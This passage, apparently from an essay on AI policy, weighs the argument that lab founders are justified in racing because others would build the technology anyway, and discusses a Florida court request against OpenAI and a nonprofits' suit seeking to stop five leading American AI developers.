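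Even so, the reply is correct only if someone else would have built the technology anyway, the founder is more careful than that person would have been, and the benefit of his care outweighs any harm from his joining the race and speeding it up. Founders are badly placed to judge how careful they are compared with their rivals. Altman and Musk thought Google needed a competitor, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found another laboratory, and each new laboratory gave the existing ones a reason to hurry.

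The reply also implies that a founder who builds a dangerous machine only because nobody can stop everyone else ought to welcome a rule that would. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit comes closer to an industry-wide policy, since the nonprofits are asking a court to stop five of the leading American developers at once. An order would still leave Chinese laboratories free to continue, so a founder could oppose it without contradicting himself, though he would find it much harder to tell the court that the danger was imaginary.
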